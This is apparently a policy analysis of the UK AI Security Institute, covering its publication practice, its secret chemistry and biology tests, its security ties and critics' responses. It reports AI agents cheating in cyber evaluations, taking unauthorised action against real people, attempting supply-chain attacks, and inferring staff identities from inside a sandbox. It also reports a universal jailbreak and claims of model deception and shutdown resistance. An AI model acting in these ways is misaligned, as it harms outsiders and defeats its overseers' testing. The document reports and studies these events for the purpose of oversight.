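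UK AISI also published findings that cast doubt on its own scores. It reported that standard tests can miss an agent's abilities when they set low limits on computing time. In July it found that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can distort a score, and it can also reveal something about the model's behaviour.

#### The incident in the institute's own tests

In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that its AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It then reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. In October the institute published two more posts, one describing changes to the security of its test systems and the work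 still to do, and the other examining why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

The disclosure embarrassed an institute whose job is to test dangerous systems safely. The incident might have become public anyway, because it affected outsiders, but the institute could have published only a short notice. It had already been somewhat open about its weaknesses in April, when it reported that an agent confined to a test environment had worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of its research.

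#### Findings in developers' documents

Some results reach the public only when a developer includes them in its system card. For example, no title or summary in the institute's own list mentions GPT-5.6 or Fable, although the system cards for both listed weaknesses the institute had found. The developer then decides how much to disclose about a fault in its own product.

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer reported that the institute was unable to test the final version properly, so the public had a precise account of the jailbreak but had to rely on OpenAI's word that it was fixed. The institute had nothing further to publish because its access was limited.

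### Chemistry and biology

Restricting information matters most in chemistry and biology, and the institute's practice there barely changed with its name. In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute reported that models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. In May that year UK AISI (2024) tested five models on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, which experts had written and the institute kept private. Both times the institute published scores and broad descriptions of the questions.

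The Trends Report disclosed more than either, but in the same style. The table shows what it disclosed and what it left out about four kinds of test.

| Test | In the report | Not in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Two sets of over 280 open-ended questions each; average scores of experts with PhDs; models' progress since 2022 | The questions and answers; models' names |
| Writing laboratory protocols | A ten-point scale; the advantage that AI gives non-experts | The protocols; the success rates behind that advantage |
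| Solving problems in experiments | Experts' scores; the lead of the best models | The scenarios; the kinds of problem that still defeat models |
| Novices working in a laboratory | Novices succeeded at hard tasks with an AI model's help | The tasks, the number of people, their success rate and any comparison group |

People with PhDs in relevant subjects averaged 38% on the biology knowledge questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. In biology, the models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022 (roughly 23%), and by 2025 the best scored about 60% above them (roughly 61%). On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, experts scored 44% in biology, and the most advanced systems scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%.

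A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Language models graded each one from 1 to 10 against a list of requirements, and a score below 5 meant that at least one essential part was missing. The institute checked the scores by having some of the AI-written protocols carried out in a laboratory. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024. They could also retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but had trouble assembling them in the right order.

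#### What a 4.7-fold advantage means

In an experiment on protocols for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol compared with a group that used only the internet. The margin of error was 2.8 to 7.9.

Odds are not the same as probability. If a fraction *p* of a group succeeds, its odds are

*p* / (1 − *p*)

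If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a 34% success rate for the AI group. AI would then have opened the task to many people who couldn't otherwise do it. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would mean a rise from 50% to 82%, and most of the danger would already have existed online. The report gives the ratio without the two success rates, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

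This gap has already misled readers. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* said that AI makes a non-expert almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol, and that the institute had tested this in a laboratory. In fact, the odds rose nearly fivefold, which means the likelihood rose by less, and the laboratory work only checked a selection of AI-written protocols. Publishing the two underlying percentages would have prevented the first mistake, and it is hard to see how they would help anyone make a virus.

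#### The unpublished laboratory studies

The institute's statement about novices is even harder to assess. It reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. (A wet lab is one where people handle real chemicals and organisms.) But some novices might have succeeded with an internet search instead, and the people who used the model most may have been the most determined. The institute said it aimed to release more of these results.

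*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a published trial by Active Site, reached a more cautious conclusion. The trial had 153 participants and used AI models from mid-2025, whose developers had switched off some of their safeguards. The models gave novices no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core laboratory tasks. About four people with AI completed them (5.2%), against about five with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. There were signs of one, since the AI group needed fewer attempts at some tasks and finished some of them earlier.

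Both findings may be right, because the tasks, the models and the amount of help could have differed. Outside scientists can examine Active Site's design to see why it might have missed an effect, but they can't examine the British studies in the same way.

In October 2026 UK AISI published two posts on biology, the first it had listed under that label. One tests whether developers can make openly released protein models safer by removing dangerous data before training. The institute found the method effective and selective, but users might be able to undo it by training the model further. The other tests whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. The posts concern safeguards and do not report the laboratory studies.

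### The case for withholding

UK AISI has explained its secrecy in a few words, writing that it withheld details of high-risk tests "to prevent misuse". The fuller argument from information hazards goes like this:

1. A realistic test of a dangerous skill contains dangerous knowledge. Checking whether a model can correct a faulty procedure for growing a pathogen requires a description of the fault and the right correction.
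2. Detailed results can also help an attacker. A list of the steps that models still get wrong shows which expertise a group would need to recruit, and a ranking of models by skill shows which one to use.
3. Publication can't be undone. If the institute withholds a harmless detail it can release it next year, but it can't recall a harmful one.
4. The possible harm is far larger than the benefit of any single disclosure. Even a small chance of helping someone cause an epidemic can outweigh the value of letting a few more scientists check a result.
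5. Details that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and AI models make it easier to combine them and fill in the gaps.

The institute's October study on rebuilding biological tools is directly relevant to scientists who publish a paper but restrict access to its software. They assume that others will find the software hard to recreate. If coding agents can recreate it from a partial description, publishing that description becomes riskier.

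These arguments, together with the need to keep answers out of models' training data, justify some omissions much better than others. They strongly support keeping the questions, answer keys, protocols and detailed failures private. They partly support hiding the names of the most skilled models, though attackers can try popular models themselves. They give almost no reason to withhold the number of participants in an experiment, a comparison group's success rate or the share of protocols that staff checked in a laboratory.

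### Whether anyone can check the results

Even when secrecy is justified, it makes testers' mistakes harder to catch. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that effective regulation needs evaluators to state their assumptions openly. The protocol test, for example, relies on the assumptions that a score above five predicts success in a real laboratory and that language models grade as a human expert would. If either assumption is wrong, the institute could report a false danger or miss a real one. Governments could then restrict useful science or approve a dangerous release.

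UK AISI's own research supports this concern. Its staff helped review 445 benchmarks for language models and found that popular ones often fail to measure what their designers intended. The reviewers could reach that conclusion because they could read the benchmarks, whereas outsiders cannot examine the institute's private tests in the same way.

Readers mostly rely on the UK institute's reputation. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), from the London foreign policy think tank Chatham House, describes the institute's technical credibility as "world-leading". The institute earned that standing largely through its published work on cyber security and testing methods. The public tests don't show how reliable its biology tests are, although the same institute runs both.

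Several arrangements could reduce the cost of secrecy without publishing hazards. Each has a weakness.

The institute currently reports aggregate results, which let the public follow a trend. But an aggregate can mislead when it leaves out the basic numbers behind it, as the 4.7-fold result shows. The institute could publish those numbers at little risk.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, used harmless bacteria as a substitute for a dangerous pathogen and published their method in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Employees with no laboratory experience had to insert supplied DNA into *E. coli*, a common bacterium, and get it to produce a marker molecule, which the researchers then tested for. One group had an AI reasoning model and the internet, and the other had only the internet. Other laboratories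 can repeat this safely. But skill with harmless bacteria may not carry over to a dangerous virus, which can be much harder to handle. The study therefore shows that the method works, but not whether AI would help a novice work with a dangerous virus, which is the question officials care about most.

A government can let security-cleared scientists outside the institute examine the full test and publish a verdict without revealing the test's contents. UK AISI already requires high clearance for its own staff in this field. In August 2026 it advertised a post in its chemical and biological team, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, that requires Security Check clearance followed by Developed Vetting, a stricter process that typically calls for about ten years' residence in the UK. The institute's standard terms require less. Reviewers with the same clearance would be few and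 mostly British, and many would already work for the government. Under the need-to-know rule, even they might see only part of a test. The advertisement also offers opportunities to publish, so clearance doesn't rule out open research.

In 2024 the institute published posts on how it writes and grades questions and how it assesses longer scientific tasks. It has since released a statistical method for checking whether language models are reliable graders. Outsiders can find errors in these methods without seeing any dangerous questions, but they can't judge whether the questions cover the skills that matter, because that depends on knowing the answers.

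The joint work with CAISI offers a further check, because a second government's scientists can see material the public can't. So far the two institutes have published joint results on models from three companies. The latest, on Kimi K3, covered only cyber skills.

### Whether money explains the difference from CAISI

According to Transformer, UK AISI has about £66 million a year, almost six times CAISI's funding, and more than three times as many staff. It also has priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. These resources alone might explain why it publishes more than CAISI, even if their policies are the same.

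The British institute can afford whole teams for alignment, control, persuasion and testing software, and most of its 72 posts since the renaming come from that work. CAISI concentrates on testing models and writing guidance.

Resources are a poor explanation for the differences between the two institutes' reports on individual models. Since each was renamed, CAISI has published five such reports, and UK AISI, with three times the staff, has published six posts about tests of named models, counting the Kimi K3 assessment for both. All five CAISI reports assess Chinese models, while the UK AISI posts also cover models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing a Chinese model costs about as much as testing an American one, so a small budget can't explain why CAISI's reports cover only Chinese models.

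A shortage of staff cannot explain why CAISI nearly stopped publishing reports after June 2026 while it was still testing models, because writing up a finished test takes far less work than running it. The reported instruction to stop publishing fits the timing better, and the AI Action Plan's request for work on Chinese models fits the choice of subjects.

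## The UK institute's ties with intelligence and defence agencies

UK AISI shares unpublished findings within government, and some go to intelligence and defence agencies. Most of its partnerships with these agencies predate its new name. The institute also requires staff to be vetted. A GCHQ official ran it for eleven months before a civilian replaced him. In July 2026 the institute moved to the centre of government, which brought it closer to the prime minister and perhaps to the security agencies.

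### Partner bodies

When ministers announced the institute's new name in February 2025, they listed the defence, security and policing bodies it would work with. The table shows what each body does with UK AISI and the earliest public evidence of the link.

| Partner | What it is | Work with UK AISI | Earliest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | The Ministry of Defence's science organisation | Assessing what models can do in dual-use science | November 2024, as a fellow partner in LASR; February 2025 for the dual-use work, described as already under way |
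| Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) | A partnership of government, universities and companies | Working out how AI could lead to serious cyber-attacks | November 2024 |
| NCSC | The national authority on cyber security, part of GCHQ | The same work on cyber-attacks | November 2024, as a fellow partner in LASR |
| Home Office | The interior ministry | Research on criminal misuse | November 2024, as adviser on a set of criminal requests |

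GCHQ's director joined the advisory board of the institute's predecessor in September 2023, so the agency's link to the institute is older than the table suggests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, spoke in February 2025 of a "deepening partnership with the national security community", which implies that a partnership already existed.

Ministers were inconsistent about whether the institute was already working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). In its press release of 14 February, the government wrote that the institute "will" partner with Dstl. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl, but he used the future tense again in his statement to Parliament that day. The work had probably begun before the renaming, and ministers then presented it as part of the change.

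The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, gave the partnership more weight. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took the link to Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to "frontier AI use within the defense and national security apparatus". Kyle described something narrower, in which the UK institute and Dstl test models for dangerous scientific skills, and did not mention supplying models to the armed forces. But a defence scientist who learns what a model can contribute to weapons research also learns what it could contribute to the ministry's own work, and the UK institute publishes no details of this programme.

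The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is the clearest case of a security partnership that the institute joined under its old name. Pat McFadden, then the senior Cabinet Office minister, launched it at a NATO cyber conference in London less than three months before the renaming. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) listed the AI Safety Institute as a partner, along with GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, the Foreign Office and two universities. LASR (2024) reported initial funding of £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund.

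It is harder to tell how much the two work together. The trade press report *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* said the institute "seems to cover a lot of the same ground". The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* lists unnamed intelligence agencies and the department that then housed UK AISI as participants, but not UK AISI itself.

#### How the work is divided

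In its research agenda of May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute described the cyber work in enough detail to show where the security bodies come in:

1. Institute staff, the NCSC and LASR identify ways in which AI could help attackers do serious damage.
2. Staff define the skills a model would need for each of these, and estimate how much expertise an attacker would need to draw them out of the model.
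3. They build automated tests for those skills. By May 2025 they had more than 80.
4. Teams of cyber and AI specialists also question the models by hand, because automated tests tend to miss the upper limit of what a model can do.
5. The institute turns the scores into estimates of real-world risk and shares them with officials and security partners.

The agencies therefore contribute mainly at the start, by sharing what they know about real attackers. The institute then builds and runs the tests, and the agencies use the results. Their early input gives the agencies some influence over which dangers the institute looks for, and outsiders can't judge whether the chosen scenarios are realistic.

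The institute's crime work also involves the Home Office, police and national security officials, who help map how criminals might use AI. The institute planned to study what criminals ask chatbots, working with AI developers and the police. This study is the part of the agenda closest to police intelligence, because it would draw on records of what people typed. The institute has not said whether the study went ahead.

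Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had also run several exercises and briefings with national security partners and other parts of government, so that officials could plan for new AI abilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. He quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on "defending the realm". The exercises and briefings were one of ten achievements he listed, and most of the others concerned research, public tools, grants and work with developers.

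### The people in charge

Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director in September 2025. According to his official UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he also led an AI research laboratory, took part in crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents, and advised on security and defence policy in London and Washington. The institute confirmed his appointment only after a reporter asked about it in October, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

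In the trade press, Hersey (2025), *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted the appointment as a step toward security and defence and "away from safety", in line with changes at similar institutes elsewhere, and Transformer expected it to strengthen the institute's partnerships with British intelligence agencies.

Hersey's prediction did not come true. While Beaumont was in charge, UK AISI published its Trends Report, publicly tested named American models and expanded its fund for alignment research. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, listed AI's mimicry of human behaviour among Beaumont's major fears, an unusual worry for a signals intelligence officer. Transformer's prediction may well be right, but most of the evidence for or against it would be secret.

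There is also little to connect his appointment to the renaming. The post became vacant because the government promoted Oliver Ilott, the founding director and a civil servant, to run AI policy in the science department. The government filled it seven months after the new name took effect, and only on an interim basis.

Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. GCHQ regained an official who knew how the institute tests models and which companies' models it tests. A director who returns to his former agency can be useful to both bodies, but he may find it harder to refuse the agency's requests while he is director.

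His successor, Henry de Zoete, has no such connection on the public record. He had advised the government on AI, technology and investment, and helped set up the institute. He also founded Look After My Bills, a startup that went through Y Combinator in 2018. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. According to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and later deputy director of the institute's research unit. Before that he worked on the pandemic response and on housing for Ukrainian refugees. By November the institute was calling both men its directors.

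The institute also had a direct link to the prime minister through Jade Leung. The UK AI Safety Institute made her its chief technology officer in 2024, and in August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. She held both roles for 13 months, an arrangement that began a month before Beaumont arrived from GCHQ and continued after he left.

On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung would leave both full-time posts at the end of the month for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would name a new AI adviser to the prime minister "in due course".

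### Vetting and the director's job

The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement for Beaumont's successor, *Director AISI*, gives the fullest public account of what the institute wants from the security agencies. It describes two equal heads leading about 200 staff, with the chief research officer responsible for science and the director for "policy, national security and operations".

Managing relations with the security agencies is one of the director's main duties. The director must lead the institute's "engagement with the national security community" and act as a "trusted interlocutor on highly sensitive issues", sometimes in urgent and high-risk situations. The officials also wanted someone who had built coalitions with national security communities, industry and foreign partners. The government chose a technology adviser, though a former intelligence officer would fit this description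 well.

The advertisement for the director's post asked for Security Check, a lower level of vetting than these duties might suggest. British officials usually need it for regular access to material marked Secret. The biology post that the institute advertised two months later also required Developed Vetting, which is for frequent access to Top Secret material. The director's post was open to citizens of Ireland and to many people from Commonwealth and European countries who had the right to work in the UK.

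Officials set these vetting levels according to what each person needs to see, so the institute's most secret work seems to be in particular teams, especially the chemical and biological one. However, the advertised level is only a minimum, and a director could go through further vetting after starting. Two advertisements from 2026 also cannot show whether vetting has become stricter since the renaming. Either way, the institute's staff would include people used to secrecy, because it has recruited from British intelligence agencies as well as from universities and technology companies.

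### The move to the centre of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since 2023. On 22 July the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government.

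Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specified that the institute would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This office combines the prime minister's staff with the core functions of the Cabinet Office, and contains the AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy. The taskforce reports to the head of the civil service and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who now attends cabinet. Its chair, Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. Ministers did not say whether the institute would report to the taskforce, or who would pass its findings to Burnham. At the end of November the institute's website still listed it as part of the abolished department.

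Ministers gave economic rather than security reasons for the institute's move. They wanted to speed up the use of AI in the civil service and make AI part of plans for growth. They also moved the Investment Security Unit, which checks takeovers of British companies for security risks, in the other direction, from the Cabinet Office to the business department. If the aim had been to gather security functions around the prime minister, that unit would probably have stayed.

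The move may still have brought the institute closer to the security agencies. The Cabinet Office has long housed the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy for ministers, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes intelligence assessments for them. The institute's staff now work in the same department as those officials. But its partner agencies are outside the Cabinet Office. Dstl belongs to the Ministry of Defence, the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and the Home Office is its own department. None of them gained authority over the institute.

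The evidence that the institute moved closer to the prime minister is stronger. On 29 November 2026 its two directors wrote to Andy Burnham about the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day he cited their letter before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and had it published. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted the directors' main conclusion that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors called this conclusion "highly uncertain". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

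Burnham acted on the warning. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He directed the institute to draft international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries.

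The directors' warning was about loss of control, the subject critics feared the institute had abandoned in February 2025. It became public within a day of its date. Intelligence agencies rarely brief a prime minister so publicly, though scientific advisers often do.

An institute that drafts the prime minister's diplomatic proposals may find it awkward to publish results that undermine them, or to criticise a company he is courting. The reorganisation could also drive away staff. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of the department "a big mistake", according to Raconteur. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that a new department initially costs £15 million or more, with a larger loss in productivity.

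### The American partner

UK AISI's closest foreign partner is CAISI. In September 2025 the British and American governments committed to "advancing the partnership" between the two bodies. Transformer reported that they agreed to develop good practice in measuring AI models and setting standards for them, to better understand the most advanced abilities, and to exchange "talent between the Institutes".

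The technical work was already under way. In the same month UK AISI described joint work with the Americans on the security of models, for which developers had given both governments deep access to their systems. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported on 6 October that they had worked with the two institutes to test and strengthen their safeguards. The institutes published their joint report on Kimi K3's hacking skills the following July. Neither government appears to have named anyone who has moved between them under the exchange.

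A staff exchange does not by itself indicate intelligence work. In May 2026 Britain made a similar promise to Australia, which was setting up its own AI Safety Institute, and the Australian ministers who welcomed it were responsible for industry and science (ITPro, *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*). However, Britain, the United States and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they already have rules for sharing secret material. Britain's exchanges with the other two could cover sensitive work more easily than exchanges with Japan or Singapore.

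American policy has since made the partnership harder to manage. The NSA director now decides which models need special handling because of their hacking capabilities. If important results about American models are held in a classified NSA process, UK AISI may have to get them through GCHQ, the NSA's long-standing British partner. That would strengthen the institute's tie to British intelligence whether or not UK ministers intended it, though this remains a possibility and has not been reported. The institute can also go to companies directly. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model.

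The two governments also disagree about what the testing is for. Burnham wants international guardrails, while Trump has dismissed the need for them, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Drawn into intelligence work, or more influential?

One interpretation is that the agencies have drawn the institute into the intelligence and defence community. The evidence for this includes a director from GCHQ and a job description that puts national security among the director's main duties. The New York Times also reported that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

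Some of the institute's unpublished work goes to AI companies, which need the details of a jailbreak to fix their models. The institute would keep those details private even if it had no contact with GCHQ. Outsiders don't know how much of the unpublished work goes to companies and how much to intelligence agencies.

The other interpretation is that the institute has gained influence while staying civilian, and events in the second half of 2026 mostly support it. The government replaced an intelligence official with a civilian as public worry about AI-assisted hacking grew. The October budget then gave the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

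Ministers gave the operational security work to others outside the institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) listed £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will look for weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, leads the programme to strengthen cyber defences across government, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. The government could have given the institute some of these jobs if it had wanted to turn the institute into a security agency.

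Both interpretations can be true, each of a different part of the institute. Its work on alignment, persuasion and testing methods is largely public, and its leaders now openly advise the prime minister on loss of control. In chemistry and biology, it works with a defence laboratory, asks some staff to undergo the stricter vetting and publishes little that others could check. If the agencies have gained a say in what the institute studies or releases, it is most likely in chemistry and biology, but there is too little public information to tell whether they have.

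## How researchers responded

Researchers outside government could judge the two changes only from the public record. Those who study bias and other social harms objected to what British ministers had cut. International relations scholars asked what happens when governments treat AI as a security matter. Groups worried about catastrophic risks cared less about the names than about whether testing would continue. From mid-2026, people in several of these fields objected to the secrecy of the American process.

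### Harms outside the British remit

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, was among the first to object. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, accepted that dealing with national security risks was an essential duty of government. But he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He also wanted the government to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, and could not tell whether it still planned to. He cited the International AI Safety Report, which had found that AI systems can amplify social and political biases. Ten days later, Kyle cited the same report to support keeping loss of control within the institute's remit.

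In the Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, feared that if the government lost interest in the data used to train models, the largest internet platforms would make the decisions about that data themselves.

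Birtwistle was right about bias, which the institute's May 2025 agenda left out, but too pessimistic about jobs, since the agenda included disruption of the labour market. Kyle partly answered the question about a plan by pointing to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, but that scheme does not test the newest models for bias, which the institute had done in its experiment on career advice. The government abolished the department in July 2026, so Kyle's answer no longer holds unless another department has taken up this work.

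Both sides also claimed public support. A government spokesperson said in SC UK's *More Than a Name* that the new mandate put the institute "precisely where the British public expects it to be". Birtwistle had called the narrower focus out of step with what the public wanted. Neither cited a survey in these comments.

The government could have given a better reply, that the institute should specialise. Discrimination is already unlawful in Britain, whatever software an employer or public body uses, and a biased decision is often easiest to judge where it is made. Scandals of the kind Birtwistle cited typically involve software that an organisation uses to make decisions about people, so an institute that tests frontier models before release would probably not have caught them. Few bodies outside the companies, by contrast, could test whether a frontier model would help someone make weapons.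 However, thousands of products may run on one frontier model and inherit its biases, and the institute had the access and staff to find those biases early.

#### A change of vocabulary

Nine months after the British announcement, Mando Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at the University of Nottingham, made a more detailed case in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). She found that the institute's public material had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes, individual welfare and public accountability. She concluded that both institutes now looked only at security risks, and that the British agenda left little room for research on societal resilience or human influence.

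The record contradicts that conclusion, since both subjects are in the agenda and the institute has published more on them since the renaming than before. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "security". Rachovitsa defines AI security as protecting AI systems from outside attack, whereas ministers used "security" for a wider set of dangers to the country.

Her evidence about vocabulary is stronger. A researcher asked to look for unequal outcomes will compare how a model treats rich and poor teenagers. An institute could do excellent work on societal resilience without ever making that comparison, because resilience concerns whether society as a whole can cope with a shock.

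She also objected to the American phrase "demonstrable risks", arguing that if officials fund research only on risks already demonstrated, the others will stay speculative because nobody studies them. The director of South Korea's AI Safety Institute had made a similar point about the British and American changes, saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, judged the British institute's legitimacy "strained" because ministers created the institute without legislation and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. It also counted the removal of civil society's concerns as a loss for affected people, who have less opportunity to contest what AI does to them. Because the institute was never a regulator, however, these people lost a possible source of evidence rather than a right of appeal. The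 point about legislation has held up well, since in July 2026 ministers moved the institute to the centre of government as freely as they had renamed it.

#### The complaint about malfunction

On the day of the British announcement, the Center for AI Policy, an American AI-safety group, objected to the scope on different grounds. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) treats the merit of preventing bias as debatable and the institute's name as unimportant. The group worried that ministers had listed only harms caused by people misusing AI, which it compared to checking an aircraft's pilot but not the aircraft. It argued that models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that people would soon rely on them in power grids, water systems and financial markets.

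For the UK, this fear lasted ten days, until Kyle's letter put loss of control back in the institute's remit. The institute's later work on self-replication and control confirmed that the remit included it. The group also hoped that the American institute would keep covering malfunction as well as misuse. Lutnick's list left out loss of control, though the centre's October 2026 guidance on AI agents covered part of it.

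### Safety standards for military AI

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the British institute might examine the dangers of using frontier models in defence, including their vulnerability to cyber-attack and the risk that an adversary could extract sensitive data from them. But she feared that it would test these systems superficially and give them "a clean chit before they are ready", and she asked for independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. AI Now did not complain that ministers had dropped bias as a concern.

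Two months later Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, explained the reasoning behind this fear. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the field of risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act, of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

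Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. A system that puts individuals first treats one person being disabled for a year as worse than 365 people being disabled for a day each, because each additional day harms that person more than the last. A system that puts society first focuses on events that kill many people. In his view, armies and autocracies lean heavily toward the second approach, while democracies use both.

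Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no government has set such a threshold for AI, and that AI companies and some safety organisations have filled the gap. These groups justify accepting more danger in military systems by invoking a race with China and speculative existential risks. They have also borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose), and loosened their meaning.

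Later events support part of this. UK AISI is not insulated from industry, because it needs developers' consent for access, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic help fund the Alignment Project. Their money goes to outside researchers, which limits the conflict of interest. In the United States, the NSA director applies a secret threshold for hacking ability, which does not set an acceptable level of risk. Still, Starr's objection to experts who decide on the public's behalf applies to the director as much as to a company's engineers.

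There is less evidence of a clean chit, since neither institute certifies models as safe.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a yardstick, because AI systems fail less predictably than people and in different ways. The institutes often compare models with people, but usually to estimate what a malicious user could gain from a model, as when UK AISI reports that a model beats scientists with PhDs on biology questions. The objection would apply if the defence ministry used the same scores to decide that a model was reliable enough for military work.

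### Securitization

In the securitization theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, security is a status that people give to an issue. Someone in authority, such as a minister, tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, including secrecy and emergency powers. The theory does not depend on whether the threat is real. Terrorism, for example, gets far more official attention than road accidents, which kill many more people. Many scholars who use the theory distrust this process because it leaves less room for scrutiny. Others, including Didier Bigo, study how experts and officials turn an issue into a security matter through routine monitoring and assessment, without dramatic speeches.

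Recent papers that apply the theory to AI mostly examine policy documents rather than the two institutes. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) labelled passages in 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press, using thirty codes, and counted the passages under each code. In Biden's 2023 executive order, 20.3% of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.6% militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, 3.3% concerned regulation and 10.7% militarization, and the report referred to China 696 times.

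In one study, researchers concluded that the US government had talked about AI in two ways. Some officials named an adversary and called for urgent action, while others described diffuse risks that agencies could manage. The study's numbers partly reflect the type of document, since a commission on national security was bound to discuss the armed forces. The texts also predate the renamings, so the study describes the language that the renamed institutes inherited.

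Their framework is still useful for classifying later events. The first two rows of the table are theirs, adapted from earlier work. The third row adds examples from the two institutes' history.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials describe the problem | Direct harm that endangers survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can manage and change |
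| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goals |
| Closest example | The secret threshold for "covered" models; the order that took two Anthropic models offline | UK AISI's testing and its work on control | CAISI's voluntary standards and NIST's consortium |

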